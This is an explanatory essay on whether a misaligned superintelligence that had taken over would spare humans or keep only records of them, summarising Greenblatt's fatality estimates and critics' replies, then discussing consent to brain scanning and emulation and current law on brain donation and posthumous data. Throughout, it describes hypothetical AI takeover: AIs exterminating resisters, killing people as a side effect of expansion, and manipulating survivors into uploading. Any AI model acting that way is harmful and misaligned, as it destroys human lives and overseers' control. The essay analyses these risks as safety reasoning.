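The AI might care about people a little, and even very weak concern could save them if keeping them took almost no resources. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could spare humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that they would ever seriously inconvenience it. The commenter argues that even a tiny preference about humans, kind or hostile, would then matter more than the extra resources an AI would gain by killing them.

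Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks an AI could by default acquire a weak preference for respecting what existing creatures want, even if its makers did only the safety work they needed for commercial reasons. He argues that humans have some of this respect, since even people who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A critic replied that humans are only one example, and that minds that developed in other circumstances will probably have other desires. The critic argued that nobody should therefore expect an AI to share a particular human value without an explanation of how it would acquire it.

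A superintelligence also won't necessarily spare people just because doing so would use few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares leaving the Earth its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Each request is for about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the total, and Arnault would refuse. Offering him a biscuit in exchange doesn't help if he can buy the same biscuit for less elsewhere. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because nobody dies when Arnault refuses. Someone who turns down such requests might still gladly pay $77 to avoid killing a person.

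### Trade with other powers

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them because others would pay for them. Turchin suggests that it could trade information about humans to alien AIs, if it ever met any, or sell the humans themselves to a benevolent AI. The alien zoo that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would begin with such a sale.

The two sides might not need to meet. In acausal trade, two agents that can never communicate each do something the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same in return. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips might spare humans because it predicted that a kinder superintelligence in an unreachable part of the universe would make some paperclips for any AI it expected to spare humans.

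Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about the survival of creatures like humans. Only a tiny fraction of them would need to offer the AI something in return for human survival, as long as they spent a reasonable share of their resources on it. But they may all have better uses for those resources, and the AI would have to care about paperclips it will never see, which he admits isn't obvious. One reader doubted that beings willing to make this trade exist, because they would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, and a trillion happy beings of some other kind couldn't console them.

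The AI might also spare humans in case someone was testing it. Turchin describes a promise Rolf Nelson made in 2007 that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate an unfriendly AI and switch that AI off if it destroyed the simulated humans. An unfriendly AI that read this couldn't be sure whether it was in the simulation, so it might behave well. Turchin notes that the threat fails if the unfriendly AI doubts that anyone will ever build the friendly one, or that the friendly one could run the simulation.

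In a forum debate, one critic of these arguments wasn't convinced that the risks to the AI were large enough to justify keeping humans, or that an AI would believe they were at the moment when it had to decide. A supporter replied with numbers. A young AI should give a chance of at least 10 per cent to being in a simulation and about 10 per cent to meeting aliens, and in each case there is a one-in-ten chance that sparing humans makes a difference. Sparing them would then remove a risk to the AI of

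0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent, which is worth far more than humans cost. But all these probabilities are guesses, and an AI might make very different ones.

Some people want to deliberately strengthen the AI's motive. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans use existing radio transmitters to warn distant civilisations, perhaps in the Andromeda galaxy, and ask them to treat any AI from Earth better if it has treated its creators well. Commenters objected that the message would need enormous energy and would almost certainly reach no one. A supporter replied that the message is really meant for the AI on Earth, much as someone might shout out of an open window to deter an attacker without knowing whether police are outside. But a superintelligence could calculate how faint the signal was, and would probably know that no one would receive it.

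What a trading AI would keep depends on what its buyers want. Those who wanted to study humans would need only stored records, but those who cared how humans fared might pay for living people or running emulations, and might object if the AI had killed the originals.

### Study and caution

A superintelligence might also keep humans for science. In an older forum debate, one participant argued that many kinds of superintelligence would study their own origins intensely, because this would help them predict what kinds of aliens they might meet. The argument would apply even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms. Hostile aliens could be the greatest threat such an AI ever faced, and it could not replace the evidence of human history if that evidence were lost. Turchin adds that an AI might want to simulate the human past to estimate how often civilisations produce AIs like itself.

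Sceptics replied that a single generation of living humans would provide more than enough data. The AI could also learn about aliens by studying other AIs or designing new forms of life, and each further experiment on humans would teach it less. Even if it ran historical simulations, the people in them would presumably have the short lives and poor living conditions of actual history.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in the human sense. They point out in If Anyone Builds It that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win, and that an AI could likewise learn about the world without finding anything fascinating. If it did want interesting minds to study, it could build some that interested it more than humans do.

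Caution might be a better reason. Killing everyone would close off options, as Turchin warns in his letter. It would also destroy a lot of unique information about each person, which would take few resources to keep but be almost impossible to reconstruct. An AI that doesn't yet know what it will need should therefore wait.

This argument mostly supports records, or at best a small number of living people. A critic of such appeals observed that conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand of them, not a billion. The reader who answered Miller's letter in the role of an AI warned that the AI's uncertainty wouldn't last, because it would eventually be able to think of everything. The AI might still keep a file after that, because deleting it would gain almost nothing. Eight billion people on a planet the AI wanted for its factories would be in much more danger.

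### Reasons to keep nothing

An AI with almost any goal would have a better use for matter than keeping today's humans alive. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into much more symmetrical objects. Even if it had a strange idea of symmetry that ranked humans highly, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and pack the clones into housing that used as few resources as possible, as egg farmers do with hens. The argument is partly a response to the plan of Elon Musk's company xAI to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity. People do discover truths, but keeping them free and happy is not the most efficient way to discover more.

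Humans would also be of little use as workers. Turchin suggests that they could sort rubbish, though he concedes that nanotechnology would do it more cheaply. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* points out that a human paired with a chess AI already plays worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI does by itself.

Living humans might also be a threat to the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might be a serious rival. Killing them could be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from whatever they build next. If several AIs are fighting each other, they may also be unable to risk any delay, because an AI that expands a few days sooner could end up with a much larger share of everything.

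Most of these objections don't apply to records. A scan can't build a rival superintelligence, and a recording of Joan's choir doesn't get in the way of a factory. So an AI that feared humans but thought they might be useful later would have good reason to kill them and keep the records, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

But an AI that killed everyone could scan them only if its method left time for scanning. If a fairly weak AI released a lethal virus to secure its takeover, most brains would decay before it had enough machines to scan them. Freezing or chemically preserving the dead would be quicker, but would still require reaching billions of bodies. Genomes would be easier to recover, because a small tissue sample is enough. Many writings and recordings would not need collecting, since AI companies have already gathered them as training data. An AI with only a passing interest in humanity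 might therefore keep a person's emails but no scan of their brain.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in September 2025, tries to quantify these motives and dangers. All its figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance of human extinction in that case and expects about 50 per cent of the people then alive to die. He defines extinction as every human in the universe dying within 300 years because of the takeover, not counting anyone who was content to become an emulation. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

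He first estimates what the AIs would lose by keeping people alive while AI industry expands. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. This would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth habitable would use more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as emulations might use around a trillionth.

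Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to pay such a price, whether from concern or from trade. A slight motive might still fail, and he gives that about a 20 per cent chance. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed expensive, or they might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. They might also just never get round to it. Human organisations, he observes, are very bad at pursuing tiny, cheap aims that have nothing to do with the rest of their work. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

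0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70 per cent.

He then allows perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI has a much stronger motive and would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for it, which reduces the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 per cent. He also makes a small adjustment because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity.

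People could also die because the AI's goals included killing them or changing them beyond recognition, or because killing them made the takeover easier.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

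If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three kinds of extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. That leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's 25. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the cases without extinction, so the average share who die is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

When a reader asked, Greenblatt said that maybe 60 per cent of his confidence in a slight motive came from trade and 40 per cent from the AI's own kindness, but that he didn't really know. He also guessed a roughly even chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the required way.

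Someone who rejects the trade arguments can repeat the calculation with kindness alone. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is kind and a 15 per cent chance that this motive fails, the chance that kindness saves people is 0.50 × 0.85, or about 43 per cent. The chance that industrial expansion kills most people then rises from 25 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that the AI would care even a little, for any reason including trade, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. On that view, expansion would have about a 90 per cent chance of killing most people.

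### Is slight concern enough?

One critic thought Greenblatt had the default backwards. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys peaches every time, rather than filling 1 per cent of the larder with apples. On this view, an AI that slightly liked humans would use every galaxy for whatever it liked best. Humans would get something only if the AI had a taste for variety, or if it grew less keen on its favourite things as it got more of them.

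The sacrifice also looks much larger in absolute terms, and an AI would need to like humans quite a lot to make it. If an AI from Earth could reach 4 billion galaxies, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates, then a billionth of them is four galaxies, with about 400 billion stars.

Greenblatt replied that the critic was describing a different kind of concern. Let *c* be the number of galaxies the AI must give up to keep humans and *N* the number it can reach. An AI that values things as the fruit shopper does keeps humans only if it values them more than *c* galaxies, however large *N* is. An AI with Greenblatt's kind of concern will give up some small share *s* of whatever it has, so it keeps humans if *s* is greater than *c*/*N*, which shrinks as *N* grows.

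He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would not keep humans. The critic answered that people and committees naturally spend a fixed share on a minor concern, but that this is a poor description of AIs produced by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. They did not resolve the disagreement, which matters a great deal because if an AI does not spend a fixed share on minor concerns, its slight liking for humans is worth practically nothing to them.

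The critic also doubted that a slight preference would last through a long plan. An AI that would save the Earth if asked for a quick decision might reconsider at every step of a project that took decades. If it had a 90 per cent chance of sticking to its choice at each of 100 steps, it would have only a 0.003 per cent chance of still saving the Earth at the end. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which is pessimistic, because an AI that had promised someone to keep humans, or had already built the shelters, would probably not start afresh each time.

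Nate Soares also objected that even if an AI had weak preferences about humans, those preferences would probably be distorted, and the people now alive would not best satisfy them. One reader expected that the usual result would be crude simulated humans who say "amazing work!!!" all day. The critic with the peaches listed other things a slightly interested AI might do with the Earth, such as fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt accepts that this could happen and allows for it in his figures, but he notes that an AI could remake the Earth and still use few resources to keep its inhabitants alive somewhere else.

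Soares was also unconvinced that an AI would make backups of humans and sell them to aliens. He thought Greenblatt was giving this a probability of more than half, which seemed far too high for such a specific story. He expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death, and he didn't think the possibility was worth mentioning when warning the public. But he welcomed what he saw as their agreement on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans, at best, as something like zoo animals.

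### What living people and records would cost

Greenblatt guessed that keeping people physically alive would cost between one and a thousand times as much as keeping them as emulations. One reader thought even a thousand was much too low, because living humans need food and air for generations, whereas an AI that wants something to trade can put them in cold storage until a buyer appears. If that reader is right, an AI with a weak motive to preserve people would nearly always choose storage.

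Greenblatt answered that preserving humans would mainly delay the AI early on, when it must either move people into shelters before its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable or scan their brains before they die. After that, giving the living humans an entire star would take a negligible share of its resources. To shorten the delay, the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, then pause briefly to fill them. The reader largely accepted this, though the delay still seemed likely to lose the AI many galaxies, even if they were a tiny share of the universe.

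A rough calculation shows why time is so costly. Suppose that probes travelling at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach everything within about 16 billion light years. If they leave a year late, the radius of that sphere shrinks by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost is about

3 × 1 ÷ 16,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a fifth of a billionth. With the earlier figure of 4 × 10²⁰ stars, the AI loses about 75 billion stars for a year's delay and 6 billion for a month's. Greenblatt's trillionth for emulations corresponds to a delay of about two days, which would be very quick work for scanning eight billion brains.

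Turchin compares the options by how much matter they would use, rather than how much time. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tons and houses six people, and he assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person. All of humanity would then need a habitat of around 100 billion tons. The Earth, which he estimates makes up half of the easily available solid material in the inner solar system, weighs about 60 billion times as much, so the habitat would take roughly one part in 10¹¹ of that material. A small group of humans could live in a single base of several thousand tons. Information about humans would need only "several milligrams" of advanced computing material, which he thinks could hold exabytes (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes).

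Several milligrams would be enough for humanity's genomes but not for its brains. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If a scan uses ten bytes to record which cells each connection joins and how strong it is, one brain takes up about 10¹⁵ bytes, or a petabyte. Joan would fill 34 of the 30-terabyte hard drives now on sale. For everybody alive, the total is

10¹⁵ × 8 × 10⁹ = 8 × 10²⁴ bytes,

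or 8 million exabytes. At one exabyte per milligram, it would weigh about 8 kilograms. That density is high but not fanciful, since DNA that stores two bits in each of its letters can in principle hold nearly half as much.

A petabyte per brain could easily be too low. Some estimates of the number of connections are several times higher, and most of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 thought that reading a memory would require details of individual molecules as well. The raw images also take up far more space than the finished wiring diagram. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so its images would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes at the same resolution.

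| What the AI keeps for 8 billion people | Data in bytes | Weight at one exabyte per milligram |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each genome | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 milligrams |
| Compact brain scans | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 kilograms |
| Raw images of every brain | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 13,000 tonnes |
| Living people in Turchin's habitat | None needed | 80 billion tonnes |

The raw images weigh about six million times less than the habitat, not counting spare copies, shielding or equipment for reading the data. An AI could save more space by keeping only the compact scans, but it would first have to know which details of a brain matter. If it guessed wrong and threw the images away, it might lose the details that made the brain Joan's.

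Storing compact brain scans would take about a ten-trillionth of the mass needed to keep people alive, but making the scans may delay an AI almost as long. A patient AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would care about the delay, so if it was willing to wait for brain scans, it might be willing to wait for shelters too. An AI with no plans to leave the solar system would lose no galaxies by waiting, and might care more about the 80 billion tonnes needed to keep people alive. In both cases, the option that takes the least material and time is to scan nobody and keep only the genomes and culture already available.

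### Newer estimates and the evidence behind them

Levin gave a much gloomier estimate in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* in 2026. He expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks the death toll will probably be either very low or nearly total, and he doubts that an AI would kill billions as a side effect of its industry but let the rest live.

Levin argues that people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them. Human defences also tend to fail all at once. For example, hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic fairly low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can suddenly rise more than tenfold. Killing about half of humanity would require just the right combination of power and intentions. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal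 ones kill everyone on board.

Levin also estimates that, if the possibility of no takeover is included, there is a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance of something in between, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. A sudden collapse of the kind he describes would also be bad for records, because the AI would have little time to scan people before they died.

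His airliner comparison is an analogy, as is most of the evidence on the other side. Greenblatt became less worried about deaths during the takeover partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. One commenter replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that countries that live off minerals need very few of their citizens, yet coups in general remain surprisingly bloodless. Another commenter thought an AI might start a nuclear war to take over. Greenblatt guessed that even a large one would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

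Estimates in the news often aren't comparable with these. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His figure isn't conditional on an AI takeover. If takeover were the only route to extinction and Greenblatt's 25 per cent were right, Hubinger's figure would imply at least a 40 per cent chance of takeover. The implied chance would be even higher if extinction took longer than ten years, which Greenblatt thinks it may. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

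Researchers could test a few of the assumptions experimentally. They could give an AI model a series of choices in which sparing some weaker creatures always means giving up the same small share of an ever larger prize. If the model keeps sparing them, its concern is the kind Greenblatt describes, and if it stops, it resembles the fruit shopper. They could also see whether the model sticks to its choice during a long project with many chances to reconsider. But a model might behave well because it suspects a test, and a superintelligence might reason its way to quite different goals. Levin adds that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. A rogue superintelligence with the same fault might not consider at all what resources keeping humans would take.

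The trade arguments are even harder to test. Astronomers could strengthen them by finding an alien civilisation, but they would still have to learn what it wanted in trade. No observation could show that someone in an unreachable part of the universe was keeping their side of a bargain.

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what most people do. Humans would lose control of the future even if an AI takeover killed only a quarter of them, so the case for preventing a takeover is strong either way. The numbers matter more for Joan. If an AI is likely to keep records but not living people, she has to decide whether she wants to be in those records.

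## Can people consent to being stored and run?

A person can choose to be in an AI's records only if someone asks them first. Even then, their consent means little if they didn't understand the question or were afraid to refuse.

Medicine has the most detailed rules about consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid if she is capable of making the decision, has enough information and agrees voluntarily. A doctor may not perform a substantial procedure on a capable adult who now refuses it, even if she agreed to it several times before, unless her refusal puts others in serious danger.

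### Six separate permissions

People consent to a particular act as it was described to them. A patient who lets a surgeon photograph her knee has not agreed to have the photograph put on a poster. Likewise, Joan could agree to a brain scan without agreeing to everything a holder might later do with the file.

| Act | What Joan would be agreeing to | Could she take it back afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
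| Scanning | One procedure, which may destroy her brain | Not if it has destroyed her brain |
| Keeping | Storage, perhaps for millions of years | Only while she is alive or awake, and only if the holder obeys |
| Running | Whatever experiences the holder allows | Only if the holder lets her stop |
| Copying | More people who remember being Joan | Each copy can object only for herself |
| Editing | Changes to her memory or character | She may no longer want to |
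| Handing over | A new holder, whom she may never have met | Only if every later holder agrees |

Copying complicates consent. If Joan agrees on Monday to let a company make ten working copies of her, each copy will remember agreeing. But Joan may have pictured herself as the one who stays at home, and the copy who wakes up in a warehouse might feel that she had volunteered somebody else.

Editing is worse because it changes the person who would have to object to it. If an edited Joan says she is delighted with the changes, that is no evidence that the original Joan would have been.

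### What Joan would need to know

Nobody can tell Joan what it is like to be an emulation, because nobody has been one. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it changes people so much that they can't fully understand it beforehand. Some think consent to such an experience can still be valid if the person had a fair opportunity to decide. Others think it is valid if the person knows how little they understand.

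*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues for a very low standard for consent. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to agree to. By this standard, Joan can agree to a scan without knowing any neuroscience. She can also agree while scientists are unsure whether scans preserve people, as long as nobody hides the uncertainty from her.

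Joan would find it harder to know what she is agreeing to if a holder asked to keep her scan for any future purpose. Since 2018, American rules have let people who give blood for one medical study authorise its use in any later study. That seems reasonable, partly because a blood sample can't become conscious. Similar permission for a brain scan could cover everything that happens to Joan whenever the scan is run, including things nobody has thought of yet.

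### Changing her mind

A paused emulation can't withdraw consent. Neither can a patient under anaesthetic, but that doesn't allow the surgeon to do whatever he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who uses a patient's unconsciousness to force an experimental procedure on him. The surgeon has grossly violated the patient's right to consent, even though the patient wasn't trying to do anything at the time.

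To find out whether Joan still agrees to storage, the holder might have to run her, which also needs her permission. She could get round this by agreeing beforehand to brief wakings at which someone asks what she wants. But a holder who disliked the answer could restart her and ask again. Suppose she would refuse 99 times in 100, depending on her mood and how the holder put the question. After 300 restarts from the same point, the chance of at least one yes is

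1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Whoever holds a person's record could ask several copies of her for consent, keep one that said yes, and truthfully report that she had agreed. Her answer counts as consent only if the holder has to accept the first one given.

Joan might instead give up her right to withdraw, perhaps because a company offers her a wonderful virtual life if she agrees to stay for ever. Many people think nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, and the same may apply to joining a clinical trial that one can't leave. One reason is that a person who can't leave is under someone else's arbitrary control, even if she is treated well. An emulation who couldn't stop would be in much the same position, so her agreement to run for ever should not count against her when she asks to stop.

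### Death, a shelter or a richer life

Greenblatt also considers consent when he counts deaths after an AI takeover. He counts an upload without consent as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection. He admits that this gets messy for people who never agreed but would accept the result, especially if the AI uploaded them because it knew they would. He doesn't think his estimates would change much if he counted every upload without informed consent as a death.

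The rule is odd as a definition of death, because a patient who agrees to a fatal operation still dies. Similarly, if an upload is only a copy of Joan, her consent can't make it more than a copy. The rule works better as a way to decide which uploads are as bad as killings.

One reader replied with a harder case, in which an AI manoeuvres humanity into choosing between dying, living in the physical world at some ordinary standard, and becoming emulations who live perhaps a thousand times better. Most people, on reflection, choose to become emulations. The reader called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". The reader thought most people wouldn't call the result death if they were fully informed, but with their present beliefs most would consider it closer to death than to survival.

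Suppose the ordinary life is in a warm, dull shelter under a mountain, and Joan chooses emulation. Her reasoning may be sound. Philosophers who have studied "undue inducement", in which a very attractive offer stops people from thinking about the risks, tend to find it rarer than bioethicists sometimes fear. Consent can also be valid when there are no good alternatives. A rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die can still agree to take it.

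Joan's case is different because the AI took away her other options. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, the philosopher David Enoch (2024) explains why this matters, arguing that people always consent to one thing rather than another. In his main example, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him. In another version, Goodguy responds to a threat by hiring a bodyguard. In both cases, Goodguy pays because of the threat and would rather pay than be hurt, but only the bodyguard may keep the money.

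Enoch thinks the difference is what Badguy and the bodyguard each owed Goodguy beforehand. Badguy owed him the option of keeping his money and being left alone, and Goodguy never agreed to pay instead of having that option. The bodyguard didn't make the threat and didn't owe Goodguy free protection.

The same reasoning applies to Joan. Her choice shows that she prefers emulation to the shelter and, presumably, the shelter to death. It doesn't show whether she prefers emulation to her old life in Hull. The AI owed her that life but took it away before making the offer, so her choice doesn't excuse the takeover.

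If a different AI had found the survivors and offered to upload them, it would be in the bodyguard's position and could rely on Joan's consent, unless it was working with the first AI. An alien civilisation that bought her file, knowing how the seller had got it, would be in a position between those of the two AIs. Enoch thinks that a bystander who receives Goodguy's money and knows about the threat should keep the money until the danger has passed and then return it. By analogy, the aliens should keep Joan safe and let her decide what happens next.

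The AI should still let Joan leave the shelter if she wants to. A similar case arose after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, when American military doctors amputated crushed legs to save their patients' lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this was permissible with the patients' consent, even if American interference in Haitian politics had contributed to the injuries. If Joan is content as an emulation, and the emulation really is her, the AI has robbed her without killing her.

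The AI could get better consent by returning the Earth before asking again. If that were no longer possible, it could at least make the shelters as pleasant as it can, whether or not anyone agrees to leave them. Medical researchers can similarly give poor patients a drug they need whether or not they join a risky trial. Greenblatt thinks that an AI with slight concern for humans might naturally avoid uploading people who regard uploading as death, unless it had no better option. If shelters take as few resources as he expects, an AI that kept them bleak would be pressuring the people inside to leave.

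### Would she have agreed?

If Joan is unconscious and dying, an AI might scan her because it predicts that she would have agreed. The AI would be relying on hypothetical consent, which is agreement that a person did not give but would have given if asked, or after reflection. Doctors rely on something like it when they give an unconscious stranger a blood transfusion.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) considers two objections, one of which is that only actual consent can give permission. Adapting Ronald Dworkin's criticism of John Rawls, Enoch says that hypothetical consent may seem to be "no consent at all", just as hypothetical water doesn't help a thirsty person.

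The other objection is that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. The unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live. That wish seems to justify the transfusion without the imagined agreement.

Enoch answers with the example of an unconscious Christian Scientist who would refuse a blood transfusion because of her religion. Her doctor thinks the religion is false, so its teachings give him no reason to withhold blood. But he does have a reason to withhold it if she would refuse, because it matters that people can live by their own deepest commitments.

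He distinguishes that value, which he calls non-alienation, from sovereignty, which is having the last say over one's own affairs. If his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she overrides a decision that is his to make, even though she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect people's commitments, but it can't replace having the last say.

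So an AI that found Joan dying could reasonably scan her if she would have wanted it to. But if it could have asked her and didn't, she would have a complaint even if it had predicted her answer perfectly. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil gives the example of a colleague who would happily lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Joan may feel the same way about her brain. Greenblatt's rule should therefore depend on whether she would accept being scanned without being asked, not on whether she would have said yes.

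What a person would accept on reflection also depends on who guides the reflection. Given enough time, a superintelligence might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Joan's eventual acceptance would show what she wanted only if the AI had not steered her towards it.

### People who would refuse

Maureen, an invented friend of Joan's from the choir, believes that her soul will go to God when she dies, and she doesn't want anyone to scan her brain. She thinks a revival would either pull her away from God or produce a talking imitation of her. One reader of Greenblatt's notes guessed, without survey data, that many religious people would rather die, especially if death wasn't too painful, than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo. Other people could refuse for secular reasons, such as thinking that uploading is death or fearing what whoever holds their record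 might do.

An AI could reply that Maureen would change her mind if she knew more, but if it imagines her without her faith, it is asking what some other woman would want. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent should reflect the commitments a person identifies with and leave out those she feels alienated from. For example, it may leave out a patient's anxiety about treatment if he wishes he didn't have it. Maureen's belief in her soul is central to her life, so the AI should not leave it out when working out what she would want.

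Doctors face a similar conflict with Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. Some Witnesses believe that their religion forbids them to accept a transfusion, but don't believe that a forced one would harm their souls. The usual rules of consent still forbid doctors to force one on them. In the same way, the AI can't justify scanning Maureen by pointing out that, if she is right, the scan won't reach her soul.

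Maureen might also waver. Suppose the AI predicts that she would panic and beg for a scan if it woke her just before she died. Enoch discusses an unconscious Christian Scientist who would accept treatment if woken, and isn't sure what her doctor should do. Her deep commitment counts against treating her, but the fact that she would agree counts in favor. If Maureen is awake and actually asks for a scan, the case for scanning her is much stronger, since the final decision is hers.

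### Can anyone wrong a stored or dead person?

Suppose Joan leaves instructions to erase her scan after she dies, but the AI keeps it and never runs it. She will never know, so it is not obvious that the AI has harmed or wronged her. Philosophers ask the same question about revealing dead people's secrets or using their bodies for research against their wishes.

*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) discusses a common argument, which it traces to the philosopher Joel Feinberg among others, that the dead can be harmed. If a man's friends betray him and mock him behind his back, this seems bad for him even if he never finds out. So harm doesn't have to affect anyone's experiences, and perhaps it can also come after death. The main objection is that the betrayed man exists, whereas a dead man, if death is the end, does not.

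George Pitcher answered in 1984 that the victim is the person who used to be alive. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), a philosophical blog post, explains his example of Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Pitcher imagined that William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. Even if Berkeley had died first and never known, he would have suffered a misfortune while alive, because his son was going to die young. By the same reasoning, if the AI keeps Joan's scan, it makes it true that her wish was already going to fail when she was still driving her bus, and she was harmed then.

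The blog post rejects this because the future is open. If the AI might still erase the scan, it isn't yet true that the AI will keep it. Pitcher's view would also mean that a life is never complete. A philosopher whose masterpiece burns after his death would have had a worse life, then a better one if someone found a copy 200 years later, then a worse one again when everybody forgot him. Joan's case would be especially awkward for this view, because her years in Hull could get better or worse for a billion years as successive holders changed their minds.

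*George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* concludes that people can wrong the dead but not harm them. Wronging someone, like remembering them, doesn't require them to be there, but harming them, like kicking them, does. An AI that promised to erase Joan's scan and then kept it would wrong her by breaking its promise, whatever this did to her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026), James Stacey Taylor thinks the dead can be neither harmed nor wronged.

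If someone can run the record, much of this dispute is unnecessary. Heathwood points out that posthumous harm is puzzling only if there is no afterlife, since a person who still had experiences after death could suffer in the ordinary way. Revival would give Joan such an afterlife if the person who woke was Joan. If the person was someone new, they would not have given consent.

### Brain donation and preservation now

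The law already gives people some control over what others may do with their brains after death. Under the Human Tissue Act 2004, an adult in England can agree to have their brain stored for research. Relatives cannot legally overrule this decision, though a brain bank may choose not to proceed against their wishes. Donors can change their minds while they are alive, but nobody can withdraw tissue that researchers have already used. Research collections often remove people's names to protect their privacy, which can make it hard to find and withdraw one person's data.

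Organisations that preserve people in the hope of reviving them ask them to sign consent forms warning that revival may never work. In the United States, these organisations commonly receive the body as an anatomical gift, as medical schools do. Orville Richardson of Iowa had arranged for one of them, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, to preserve his head, but when he died in 2009, his brother and sister buried him instead. An Iowa appeals court ruled in 2010 that they had no right to override his decision and that Alcor could have the body dug up. By then he had been buried for more than a year, and probably very little of his brain could still be saved.

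English courts treat a person's wishes about their body after death as important but not binding. In 2016 a dying 14-year-old girl asked the High Court to let her be frozen, while her divorced parents disagreed with each other about it. Since her wishes would not be binding, the judge gave her mother the right to make the arrangements.

None of these people can withdraw once they are in storage. Someone else has to notice if the terms change or the organisation breaks them, and respond.

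### Personal data after death

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover dead people's data, though it lets member states make their own rules for it. British data protection law also covers only the living. Joan could normally ask a company to erase her brain scan if she withdrew her consent, but she would lose that right when she died.

France has gone further and, since 2016, has let people leave instructions about keeping, deleting or passing on their personal data after death. They can change these instructions at any time, and a company can't remove this right in its terms of use.

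In 2025 the Danish government proposed a new right against realistic digital imitations of a person, which would last until 50 years after the person's death. The proposal responds to publicly shared deepfakes. It would help Joan's family if someone published a deepfake video of her, but it would not stop a holder from keeping her scan or running it in private.

### What an advance instruction could bind

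Joan's instructions can bind people who have to obey a court, as Richardson's eventually did. They can't bind an AI that has taken over, because nobody could enforce them. An AI that cared what she wanted could still use them instead of guessing. A written refusal would be particularly useful to Maureen, because it would make it much harder for the AI to claim in good faith that she would have agreed.

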